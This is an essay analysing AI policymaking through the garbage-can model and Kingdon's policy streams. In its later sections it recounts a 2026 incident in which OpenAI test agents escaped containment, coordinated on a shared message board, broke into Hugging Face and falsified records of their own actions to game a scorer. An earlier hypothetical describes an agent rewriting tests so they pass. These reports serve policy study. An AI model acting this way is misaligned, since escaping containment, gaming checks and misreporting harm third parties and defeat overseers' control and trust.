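Some of these answers need qualification. Fioretti and Lomi attribute the result about important choices to the rules of access, and those rules probably also explain part of the same result in the 1972 program. The final "no" is debatable because, in their results, restricted access could lengthen or shorten waiting times, depending on the decision structure.

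The evidence that participants keep meeting the same problems is also weaker than it looks. In a separate set of runs that started with 200 each of participants, opportunities, solutions and problems, 63.2% of participants' meetings with problems were with ones they had met before, compared with 13.4% for opportunities and 15.5% for solutions. Fioretti and Lomi estimated these figures by treating the meetings participants spent on stuck decisions as the repeat meetings. The figure for problems is much higher because participants rarely met problems anywhere else. It therefore mostly measures people stuck in one place, whereas Cohen and colleagues described people who follow the same problems from one choice to another.

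One of the more practical results from 1972, that restricting which choices a problem could reach left fewer problems unsolved, did not hold in the rebuild. There, hierarchical and specialized access sharply increased the number of unsolved problems. A likely reason is that restricted access stops problems from leaving for other choices in the 1972 program, but in a program where everything moves by chance, it mostly keeps problems from reaching choices where they could be solved. Neither result is a good basis for advising Congress to tighten or loosen committee jurisdictions over AI.

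The rebuild also does not show solutions seeking out problems. Its solutions are separate but drift at random, and an efficient solution works equally well on any problem. Fioretti and Lomi suggest that later versions could let specific solutions attach only to specific problems. Modeling Commons' *The Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, another version with random meetings, adds an "availability structure" that can limit how freely solutions move. A researcher could use this limit to represent policy measures available only to certain committees or agencies, but would still have to add how well each solution fits each problem.

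### Why oversight is so common in the rebuild

Fioretti and Lomi attribute the large number of decisions by oversight to chance. An oversight requires three things to be on the same square, while a resolution requires four, which happens less often.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a participant, an opportunity and a solution have met, and let q be the probability that at least one problem is on the same square. If everything moves independently, then:

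share of such meetings that end in oversight = 1 − q

share of such meetings that end in resolution ≤ q

If q is 0.2, 80% of these meetings end in oversight. Fewer than 20% end in resolution, because one participant is not enough to solve a problem of difficulty 1.5. Adding more problems raises q, but it also puts more problems on the same square, where they are harder to solve together. This may be why Fioretti and Lomi found more oversight than resolution even at settings very far from the standard ones.

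Much of this result therefore follows from the assumption of random movement. In the rebuilt model, a problem is present at a decision only by coincidence, but a congressional committee often holds a hearing because of a problem. After an AI company discloses a serious incident, the chance that the incident comes up at a hearing on AI safety is far higher than 20%.

Randomness does not always have this effect. Knudsen and colleagues ran a smaller version of the 1972 program in which simulated participants chose where to work at random. These participants solved an average of 6.04 out of 16 problems, compared with 2.64 under the original rule, and the share of choices made by flight or oversight fell from 60% to 42%. Choosing at random spread the participants out, while the original rule sent them all to the choice that looked easiest to finish. The high rate of oversight in the rebuild probably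 comes from the random movement of problems, not of people.

Glynn and colleagues show another way an organization can dispose of problems without solving them. They treat the organization as a queue, in which problems arrive at random and the first free person takes the next one. Even if people have enough time on average, the queue grows quickly as they get busier. With one person who is busy a fraction ρ of the time, the average number waiting is ρ² / (1 − ρ). This is 0.5 if she is busy half the time and 8.1 if she is busy 90% of the time.

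The researchers then let the organization drop problems that had waited too long. This made the time to deal with a problem shorter on average and more predictable, but the organization solved fewer problems. Their example is a telephone operator who cuts off a caller with a time-consuming request, which is more likely if the operator's pay depends on the number of calls. An agency that had to close AI cases quickly would have a similar reason to drop the difficult ones. Glynn and colleagues note that dropping problems may be unrealistic where the media, investors or social movements keep pressing an organization about them, as they often do with AI.

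Decisions that solve no problem therefore appear in programs with quite different mechanisms, which is better evidence than any one program could provide. But their frequency differs between simulations. The figures on repeat meetings imply that only about one decision in nine solved a problem in those runs, while more than half did in the program of Knudsen and colleagues when choice was random. The simulations therefore cannot establish that most decisions in a real legislature solve no problem.

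### Tests outside the computer

The laboratory experiment by Knudsen and colleagues comes closest to testing the model directly. They recruited 64 people in Odense and Venice, divided them into 16 groups of four and had each group play ten rounds. The more problems a group solved, the better its members' chances of winning money.

The groups made 62% of their choices by flight or oversight, compared with 60% in the program, and solved an average of 2.98 of 16 problems. Individuals worked on the choice closest to completion 57% of the time and on the one furthest from it 34% of the time. The groups did not improve with practice, and players said in interviews that they confused each other when they changed strategies.

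In an experiment by Knudsen and colleagues, people who wanted the same thing and had money at stake still made many decisions that solved nothing. The experiment tested only how people allocate their effort, because software moved the problems by the 1972 rule and players had no solutions to promote. It therefore supports what the model says about wasted decisions but doesn't test what it says about solutions.

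Open-source software provides evidence from real work. In 2012 Lomi, Conaldi and Tonellato studied which programmers worked on which bugs. According to Glynn and colleagues' summary, a core group of programmers had a larger group of "nomads" around it, and fewer people worked on hard bugs. The more programmers a bug had already drawn, the more it continued to attract.

The nomads are a good example of fluid participation, and the avoidance of hard bugs is roughly what the 1972 rule predicts. The crowding also suggests that herding is not just an artifact of the program. Legislators may crowd around an AI issue because their colleagues are already there, but they also have voters and party leaders to consider, so herding among legislators needs its own evidence. None of these findings concerns programmers who had a ready-made fix and went looking for a bug.

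Glynn and colleagues also cite Levitt and Nass's 1989 research on textbook publishing as a case where researchers observed flight and oversight. In general, though, they find that work on the model has relied more on simulations than on empirical studies. Later work has not changed this much. Ando and Tsurusaki's 2025 study is another simulation, and Joshi and Chakraborty studied real banks but focused on data scientists' influence on other experts. None of these studies makes the comparison that matters for AI policy, which is between how readily people adopt existing solutions that fit a problem and how readily they adopt those that do not.

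### What may be carried over to AI policy

The parts of the model differ in how much weight they can bear:

- As a finding, organizations can make many decisions without solving the problems in front of them, even when their members share a goal. Several simulations and a laboratory experiment support this. The number of AI bills a legislature passes is therefore a poor measure of how much it has done about misalignment.
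- As a hypothesis, officials attach existing instruments to evidence of misalignment with little regard for fit. The simulations could not test this, but the records of particular decisions can.
- As a description only, a legislature is an organized anarchy in which four streams meet. These terms help to sort out who brought what to a decision on AI, but almost any decision can be retold in them, so a successful retelling does not show that the model explains the decision.

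## From organizations to governments, and how to tell attachment from fit

The simulations of the garbage-can model left out the people who carry a favorite answer from one problem to the next. The political scientist John Kingdon made them central when he applied the model to the US federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). After citing Cohen and colleagues, he wrote, "On the face of it, this looks a lot like the federal government." Levine quotes the remark in *In Defense of Institutions as “Garbage Cans”* and observes that Kingdon judged the process less harshly than Cohen and colleagues did and thought messy processes had their virtues.

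### Kingdon's streams and windows

Kingdon kept the idea that several streams run through a government and that each develops on its own. In passages in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he writes that people develop solutions partly out of self-interest, such as to keep a job or enlarge their unit, and not because a problem has come up.

He reduced the four streams to three. As Signé (2026) explains in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a Brookings Institution report, Kingdon folded participants and choice opportunities into a "politics stream", because he wanted to explain the content of policy more than the workings of organizations. The result is the multiple streams framework:

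- In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should deal with, often after a dramatic event or complaints about an existing program.
- In the policy stream, specialists develop and compare proposals.
- The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and changes in public mood.

A policy window is a short period in which someone can join a problem, a proposal and favorable political conditions. A crisis can open one, and so can the advocates Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say the multiple streams framework explains policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. A break-in by an AI agent is such a problem, because people may see it as misuse, an accident or misalignment.

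Lobbyists now use Kingdon's vocabulary. On September 9, 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". Semafor reported that he thought several serious proposals were already circulating in Congress, as Kingdon would have expected.

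A dramatic event does not open a policy window by itself. Signé cites research by Thomas Birkland (1998), who found that the effect depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organized groups are ready to act. Evidence of misalignment often has an unclear cause. If Birkland is right, such evidence may have no effect unless an organized group takes it up, and that group will probably already have a proposal.

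Kingdon compared the policy stream to the "primeval soup" in which life began. Ideas circulate among researchers, congressional staff and interest-group analysts, who combine them and try them out in papers, hearings and draft bills. This "softening up" can take years, and only some ideas survive it. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, lists technical and financial feasibility among the criteria for survival, along with "value acceptability", which means that a proposal agrees with the values of the people who would adopt it.

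The 1972 program had no such filter, since its single solution suited every problem equally well. With Kingdon's filter, a proposal has usually passed some test of quality before a window opens, but specialists test it against the problem they have in mind at the time. If an advocate later offers it for a different problem, nothing in the process ensures that anyone will retest it. For example, a plan to keep hostile users away from a model could be practical, cheap and popular, and still do nothing about a model that misbehaves on its own.

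Nikolaos Zahariadis (2003), in a passage that Hudson quotes on his website, argued that a window in the problem stream encourages "consequential coupling", in which policymakers identify a problem and then look for a suitable solution. When a window opens in the politics stream, for example after an election, they tend to start with a solution and look for a problem to attach it to. An AI incident opens a window in the problem stream, so Zahariadis's argument implies that fit should matter more after an incident than after an election. Attachment without fit would therefore be better evidence for the garbage-can account if it followed an incident than if it followed an election.

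Other revisions deal with what happens after a proposal reaches the agenda. Signé describes a version by Nicole Herweg and colleagues (2015) that separates the agenda window from a later decision window, in which parties and veto holders determine whether the proposal becomes law. Even if a senator attaches a bill to an incident, Congress may never pass the bill. Michael Howlett and colleagues (2015) added a "programme stream" for existing policy instruments, which limit and enable new policy.

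### One proposal for three problems

Kingdon's example of a solution in search of a problem is federal money for urban mass transit. Advocates first argued that it would reduce traffic congestion, later that it would reduce pollution, and, when energy was short, that it would reduce dependence on foreign oil. One of them explained to Kingdon, "What's hot this year that I can hang this on?"

This sounds cynical, but the proposal may have suited all three problems. Driving contributed to congestion, pollution and oil imports, so a subway would have helped with each if enough drivers had switched to it. It would have done much less for a problem unrelated to driving, however much attention that problem was getting.

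Levine defends the advocates on broader grounds. He thinks a program's success depends on the people who carry it out, so an organization benefits from members who are committed to particular ideas and will work to make them succeed. He also thinks officials can judge other people's arguments reasonably well, even when those arguments are rationalizations. His defense is more convincing for services than for legal rules. A committed transit manager can change a bus route that nobody uses, but commitment doesn't help an inspector much if the law doesn't apply to the AI system she is inspecting.

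### Which ideas about AI reached US policymakers

Schiff used Kingdon's framework to study how the US government set its AI agenda between 2016 and 2020. He began with 66 key strategic documents that the government had collected on AI.gov. He dropped one duplicate and two that hardly discussed AI, then coded the other 63, about 2,300 pages, paragraph by paragraph. His codes covered problems, solutions, framings of AI, statistical indicators, and "focusing events", which draw attention to a problem.

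He classed an item as "traditional" if it concerned matters such as economic growth, technical progress or international competition, and as "transformative" if it concerned social and ethical aims. Nearly 96% of the focusing events and 84% of the indicators were traditional. The documents barely reflected efforts such as the AI Incident Database, which had cataloged hundreds of social and ethical harms. Recording incidents therefore does not ensure that officials will mention them or act on them.

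Schiff counted which frame each document used most, and innovation led in 40, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. The frames were more balanced in how many documents they appeared in, with innovation in 59, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. Ethical aims often served economic ones, as when agencies wanted the public to trust AI so that more people would adopt it.

The most common policy "problem" was how to realize AI's benefits. Transformative problems made up only about 16% of the total, including value alignment, the category closest to misalignment. Schiff counted misuse by hostile actors as traditional. The four most common solutions, which together accounted for 53% of mentions, were cooperation, research and adoption, access to data, and training for workers. Risk assessment, monitoring and reporting belonged to a "hybrid" group that could serve either set of aims.

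Schiff offers three possible explanations for why ethics translated only weakly into policy. Some proposals may have been unacceptable to policymakers, and others may have seemed technically infeasible. Agencies also appeared to narrow broad ethical aims to the work they already did. The federal road-safety agency, for example, could comfortably address the safety and cybersecurity of self-driving cars, but not social inequality. This last explanation supports the claim that officials respond to new problems with existing instruments, although it does not depend on chance or timing.

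The evidence is limited because Schiff did all the coding himself, mostly on executive-branch documents, and the period he studied ended before the release of ChatGPT. Five of his seven categories of focusing event were traditional, so if mentions had been spread evenly across the categories, 71% would have been traditional. His figures show what agencies wrote about, but not why officials chose one instrument over another.

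### Newer studies of AI policy

A follow-up by Schiff (2024), which Signé summarizes, found that public attention to AI on social media influenced policymakers' attention, but only when the public discussed AI's economic effects rather than its ethical implications. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that a different framing mattered in the UK, which changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. Her study examines the role of ideas and does not use the streams framework.

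Other researchers have focused on companies. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event that increased the power of large technology firms. They conclude that these firms exert influence within and across all the streams, mainly in their own interest. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), the same researchers develop the idea of an actor that plays many roles across streams and stages of policymaking. They argue that such firms can influence how people frame problems and which solutions look practical, according to the National University of Singapore article *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*.

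The garbage-can model needs its streams to be at least partly independent, so it has difficulty with a case like OpenAI's. The company's agents broke into Hugging Face, it published a technical report on the incident, and it then asked Congress for safety rules. If a single company supplies the problem, much of the evidence and a proposed solution, chance plays a smaller part in bringing them together.

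The framework also makes weak explanations easy to write. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) applies it to Persian Gulf countries and infers from Bahrain's lack of a comprehensive national AI strategy that its politics stream is weak. Weak politics can't then explain why Bahrain lacks a strategy, because that lack was the evidence for weak politics. Cairney (2017) complains that most scholars apply the framework superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results, much as critics complained that the original model was hard to test.

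### Four questions about fit

None of these studies tests whether an instrument would act on the cause of the problem. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, from ITIF, a technology think tank wary of regulation, comes closer. ITIF sorted 28 concerns about AI by the kind of response it thought each deserved, recommending AI-specific regulation for four and no new policy for five. It placed data breaches under general regulation because AI had not created the underlying risk. This is an argument about fit, but a category such as "AI-specific regulation" is too broad to show whether a particular rule would work.

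No published test of fit for misalignment appears to exist. The four questions in the table below are inferred from the definition of fit.

Suppose a developer trains an AI agent to repair software and rewards it whenever automated tests pass. The agent learns to rewrite the tests so that they always pass. The developer's engineers use it for months before anyone outside the company can. Congress then considers two measures. One would require every publicly available model to have a kill switch, a means of shutting it down quickly. The other would let inspectors examine the developer's training records once the developer learned that an agent had falsified results.

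| Question | Kill switch | Inspection of training records |
|---|---|---|
| Would the trigger fire? | Probably not, since the rewritten tests look like successful repairs | Only after the developer notices the falsified results |
| Would it yield information about the cause? | No | Yes, if the records show what the training rewarded |
| Does it reach the place where the behavior arises? | No, because it does not cover training or internal use | Yes, if the law covers models before release |
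| Does its remedy change the cause? | No, since the next agent trained with the same reward may learn the same trick | Only if the developer then changes the reward, or inspectors can make it do so |

Neither measure fits perfectly, but the inspections fit better. A measure's other merits hardly matter in a case that never triggers it. Reach is especially important for AI because developers can use a model internally long before they sell it, and a rule that takes effect at the sale comes too late for anything that happened in training.

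The kill switch could still be useful. If an agent were visibly spreading through a company's network, shutting it down would limit the damage even if no one understood the cause. That is a good reason to adopt the switch, but sponsors should not present it as a cure for misalignment.

The answers also depend on the diagnosis. If an outsider had planted an instruction to rewrite the tests, the case would be misuse, and officials would learn little from records of the training reward. While the cause is unknown, the question about information matters most, because officials need a diagnosis to choose a remedy that fits.

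### Four signs of attachment without fit

A poor fit shows that an instrument is wrong for a problem. It does not show that officials ignored fit when they chose it, since they may have made an honest mistake. The history of the choice can provide four signs that they attached the instrument regardless:

- The instrument existed before the evidence did.
- Its advocates offer the same instrument for unlike problems.
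- Its content does not change as the cause becomes known.
- It would have made no difference if it had been in force at the time.

The first sign proves nothing on its own, because good policy often requires preparation. Cairney describes successful policy entrepreneurs as having a solution ready before the opportunity arrives. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) likewise stresses that public attention can shift suddenly, while policy work is slow and continuous. A legislature that began drafting only after an incident might finish after public attention had moved elsewhere.

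In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm urges people worried about AI risk to prepare proposals for this reason. One precedent in the post is a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which gabsherm says drew heavily on recommendations a federal commission published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020. If so, the law shows the first sign, but a duty to report cyber incidents is still a reasonable response to a hack.

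The fact that a measure existed before the event it was meant to address is only a weak sign of a bad fit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of badly fitting measures existed beforehand, but so did 90% of well-fitting ones. Learning that a measure existed beforehand would multiply the odds of a bad fit by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which would raise a 50% chance of a bad fit to about 51%.

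The second sign is more informative, but only if the problems have different causes. A senator who offered the same kill switch as an answer to falsified tests, lost jobs and bad medical advice from chatbots would easily meet that condition. Mass transit would not, because all three problems it was meant to solve came partly from cars.

To look for the third sign, a researcher can compare drafts of a bill from before and after an investigation. If 80% of badly fitting measures but only 40% of well-fitting ones stayed the same, an unchanged text would double the odds of a bad fit. Nobody has measured the real percentages. Representative Subramanyam's request to amend the FRONTIER Act is evidence against a bad fit. A bill may also stay unchanged because its text was already right, or because investigators did not find the cause before the vote.

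The fourth sign requires a detailed record of the event. The researcher asks whether the instrument, had it been in force, would have prevented the behavior, ended it sooner, or revealed something people did not otherwise learn. If not, its sponsors should not cite that event as a reason to adopt it, though it may still help with other events. The third and fourth signs are most persuasive together, when officials learned the cause, had time to respond, and still promoted an unchanged instrument that would have done nothing about it.

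### Three rival explanations

Even then, the garbage-can account would not be the only explanation. Its distinctive claim is that the choice of instrument depends heavily on which proposals and advocates were available when the event occurred, so the same event a year earlier or later could have led to a different response. Three other explanations also predict that officials will often turn to existing instruments, but for different reasons.

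The first is that officials search near the symptom. March developed this idea with Richard Cyert in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), before he worked on the garbage-can model. They argued that an organization first looks for a solution near where the problem appeared and near what it already does. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) similarly summarizes later research as showing that, under uncertainty, institutions search near existing solutions and reuse routines.

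Gaikwad and colleagues also give an example of a persistent routine. In 2020, the US government required federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. A 2024 memorandum added duties to notify people and let them opt out, and its 2025 replacement removed those duties but kept the inventories. The inventories may have survived because agencies already knew how to make them, although political preferences could also explain the change.

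If officials look for solutions near the symptom, two patterns should appear that the garbage-can model does not predict. First, the visible form of an event should predict the response, so a break-in should lead to security rules even when a bill on model testing has better-placed advocates and a vote the following week. Second, officials should search more widely if their first solution fails.

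Interest politics is another possibility. Companies, agencies and professional groups may support the instruments that bring them money or authority, or that cost them least. *Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) uses the term "instrument constituencies" for groups that form around particular policy tools. A firm that sells AI testing, for example, has a reason to recommend testing after almost any incident.

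Kingdon also thought that people promote solutions out of self-interest, so the presence of interested advocates doesn't show which account is right. The accounts differ on what decides the outcome. If interests decide it, supporters and opponents should line up according to who gains and who loses, and the same powerful groups should keep winning whether the timing is good or bad. A measure that fits the problem well but threatens those groups should fail even when a policy window is open. Under the garbage-can account, it would have a fair chance if its advocates were present at the right moment.

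The last rival explanation is that officials deliberately reuse tools that work well enough. They may know that an existing instrument is imperfect but use it because it is legal, cheap and quick, as Levine's defense of standing solutions would suggest. If so, we would expect officials to compare it with alternatives, acknowledge its limits, adapt it as they learn more, and reject available tools that fit very badly. If the garbage-can account is right, fit should influence their choice of tools much less.

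Committee reports, rejected amendments and agency memos are the best places to look for evidence that separates attachment from fit. An official might write in a memo that a testing rule would not explain an agent's behavior but could take effect within a month, while a better rule would take two years. The memo would show that she was reusing a tool deliberately. Without it, the same decision could look like attachment without fit.

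## What was proposed after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the AI model host Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI announced the breach, members of Congress were already presenting bills as the answer. Investigators later published detailed accounts of the cause, so readers can compare the proposals with what went wrong.

### The breach

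The trouble began in May, according to OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26. Some agents in training had received tasks that required files they could not reach. One tried to get onto the internet by breaking into a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The attempt failed, but four days later another agent left a note on the same service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents were soon using the service as a message board, and by May 26 some had reached the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the internet access around that time.

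On June 26, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. An alert the next day led OpenAI's responders to the test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' traffic caused the service to fail. OpenAI then discovered how far the agents had got, took the service offline, fixed the weakness they had used, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents had been working together.

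The next day, agents built a new message board by a different method. They also found another way onto the internet, where they came across login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service. They gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and announced this on July 21.

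The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the period under review and could redact non-public information. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable.

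OpenAI and METR differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to the test, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. If METR is right, the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

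### Misalignment, containment and OpenAI's choices

Several facts point to misalignment. METR found that some agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because it might help other agents cheat. That would meet even Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires a system to cause harm knowingly. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also falsified the record of some of their own actions, mostly in small tests of a trick meant for the scorer.

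OpenAI traced part of this behavior to training. It had told one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. During one training run for the model that did most of the hacking, agents increasingly probed their surroundings in forbidden ways.

Other facts point to poor containment. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they shared a package service and a credential, which let them find each other. Unknown flaws in the service let them escape containment.

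OpenAI's own choices mattered too. It had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate. It also unintentionally set the agents impossible tasks. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

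After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack computer systems during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. This is OpenAI's own result, but it suggests that the test conditions made a very large difference. The conditions don't fully explain the attacks, though, because the ChatGPT setup was restraining a tendency the model already had.

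A measure would therefore have changed the event if it had led someone to stop the tests in June or early July, made the test environment harder to escape, or altered what the training rewarded.

### The shutdown bill

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend or shut down their most expensive AI systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown.

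The sponsors' statement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". One was the Hugging Face breach, and the other involved Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic with advanced hacking abilities. The statement says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut the models down. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* corrects this: the department barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended everyone's access because it could not check nationality in real time.

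The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) predates the news of the breach. The text on Lieu's website is stamped 1:07 p.m. on July 13, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. Some of the language may be older still, since a 2025 U.S. Senate bill had already defined "loss-of-control scenario", a term that Lieu and Moran's bill also uses. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) called the bill a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", but the stamp suggests otherwise.

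The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a structured test. Tom's Hardware pointed out the problem in the week the sponsors introduced the bill. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. However, the bill's duties apply to companies that offer the system to others, and the model that did most of the hacking was for internal research only. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, played a smaller part.

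The larger problem is that OpenAI could already shut its models down. It stopped the hacking tests soon after investigating an alert on July 19, but it had not decided to do so in June. The bill's 15-day reporting deadline would also have been too late. Even if the 15 days had started on June 27, when responders traced the first alert to the test, they would have ended on July 12, in the middle of the attack.

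The bill fits the Anthropic case no better. The secretary may order a shutdown only after a covered incident. The definition covers things a system has done, such as sabotaging a shutdown or causing at least ten deaths, but not its skill at hacking.

### The FRONTIER Act and the proposals around it

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day, with Lori Trahan and four other cosponsors. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans from the developers of the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released on June 4.

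Journalists helped link this bill to the breach. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), a story about the breach, covered both bills. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) opened with the escaped agents and presented Obernolte's bill as the remedy. Obernolte himself spoke of protecting Americans from catastrophic risk and giving developers clear rules.

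The audits might have helped, but only if they extended to internal tests of unreleased models. An auditor who looked at OpenAI's test environment in June could then have found the shared service, and perhaps the messages on it. The early signs at OpenAI were far from catastrophic. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed private auditors for AI and promotes it to policymakers, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to press companies earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

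The June draft also included money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* puts the amount at $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Obernolte was therefore backing the Center a month before the breach. The Center's standards would be voluntary, so they could have prevented the escape only if they had covered how to isolate test agents and OpenAI had followed them.

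Two other proposals came from organizations close to the event. METR urged AI companies to log cases of agent misbehavior and investigate the worst to find out what "motives" lay behind them and how training and deployment had produced those motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers do this work. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for national safety rules in the Chris Lehane article that borrowed Kingdon's image of an open window.

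### A hearing on disaster management

On September 30, the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census heard testimony about the breach. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that an advocacy group had sued OpenAI the day before under California's computer-access law.

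Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, and asked why "If you break it, you pay for it" should not simply be standard legal doctrine. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing negligence and product-liability law might cover some cases. He asked Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless, for AI agents that cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and a host of AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure, so the breach might have fallen outside Ohm's proposal too.

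Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, recommended independent evaluation throughout development and closer monitoring during training, testing and deployment. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described an attack on a Mexican water utility in which a person used AI to try thousands of passwords. He wanted information about cyberattacks to be shared better and utilities to have a clearer federal contact during an attack. Several senators wanted to discuss whether stricter rules would let China get ahead.

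The hearing looked much like the garbage-can model. It was about agents that had escaped from a test, but it also covered password attacks on a water company and competition with China, and witnesses tended to recommend measures close to their own line of work. Still, the subcommittee was a defensible place to discuss the subject, because its parent committee deals with homeland security and an attack by AI agents could well become a disaster that federal agencies have to manage.

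In the model's terms, the problem had fairly open access to hearings, because a chairman who cared about it could schedule one. Its access to legislation was narrower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill. A committee can also hold a hearing on a remedy it cannot enact. Civil liability usually belongs to the Judiciary Committee, so Hawley's argument would probably have to move there before it could become law.

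### The proposals compared

The last column in this table gives inferences from OpenAI's chronology and from what each person or organization proposed.

| Who | Instrument | Did it exist before the breach became public? | Problem named | Would it have changed the event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran | Shutdown capability and federal shutdown orders | Yes, in a text dated July 13 | "Rogue" models and models with dangerous abilities | Probably not |
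| Obernolte and Trahan | Audits, incident reports and risk plans (FRONTIER Act) | Yes, the bill grew out of a June 4 draft | Catastrophic risk and conflicting state laws | Perhaps, if auditors examined internal tests |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, in the June 4 draft | Threats to security, safety and jobs | Probably not |
| Subramanyam | Containment language in the FRONTIER Act | No | Agents that escape from their developers | Perhaps, depending on the wording |
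| METR | Investigations of why agents misbehave | No, although METR already collected such cases | Misalignment | Perhaps, if an inquiry had followed the signs in May |
| Hawley and Ohm | Liability for damage | Yes, as general legal doctrine | Harm caused by AI systems | Only by making OpenAI more cautious |
| Hobbhahn | Outside evaluation and monitoring during training | Unclear | Models that knowingly deceive people | Probably, if someone had acted on the results |
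| Gaudette | Sharing of information on cyberattacks | Yes, he wanted to update existing authority | Attacks on utilities | No |
| OpenAI | National safety rules | Partly, since Lehane pointed to bills already in circulation | AI safety in general | It depends on the rules |

Most of these measures were older than the news of the breach, which supports the claim about attachment but says little about fit.

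The AI Kill Switch Act shows the other signs of a solution attached to problems it doesn't fit. Its sponsors offered it for two different problems: agents that misbehaved in a test, and products whose abilities alarmed the government. It probably would have made no difference to the breach if it had already been law. Its content has also stayed the same, even though OpenAI's technical report had been public for three months by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as of November 26, and the description matches the July 13 draft on the exclusion for testing, the cost and revenue tests, the reporting deadline and the fines.

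The unchanged text is weaker evidence than it might seem, because committees usually make the changes and this bill was still waiting in committee. Sponsors can propose changes sooner, though. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of planned revisions to the FRONTIER Act without waiting for a committee vote.

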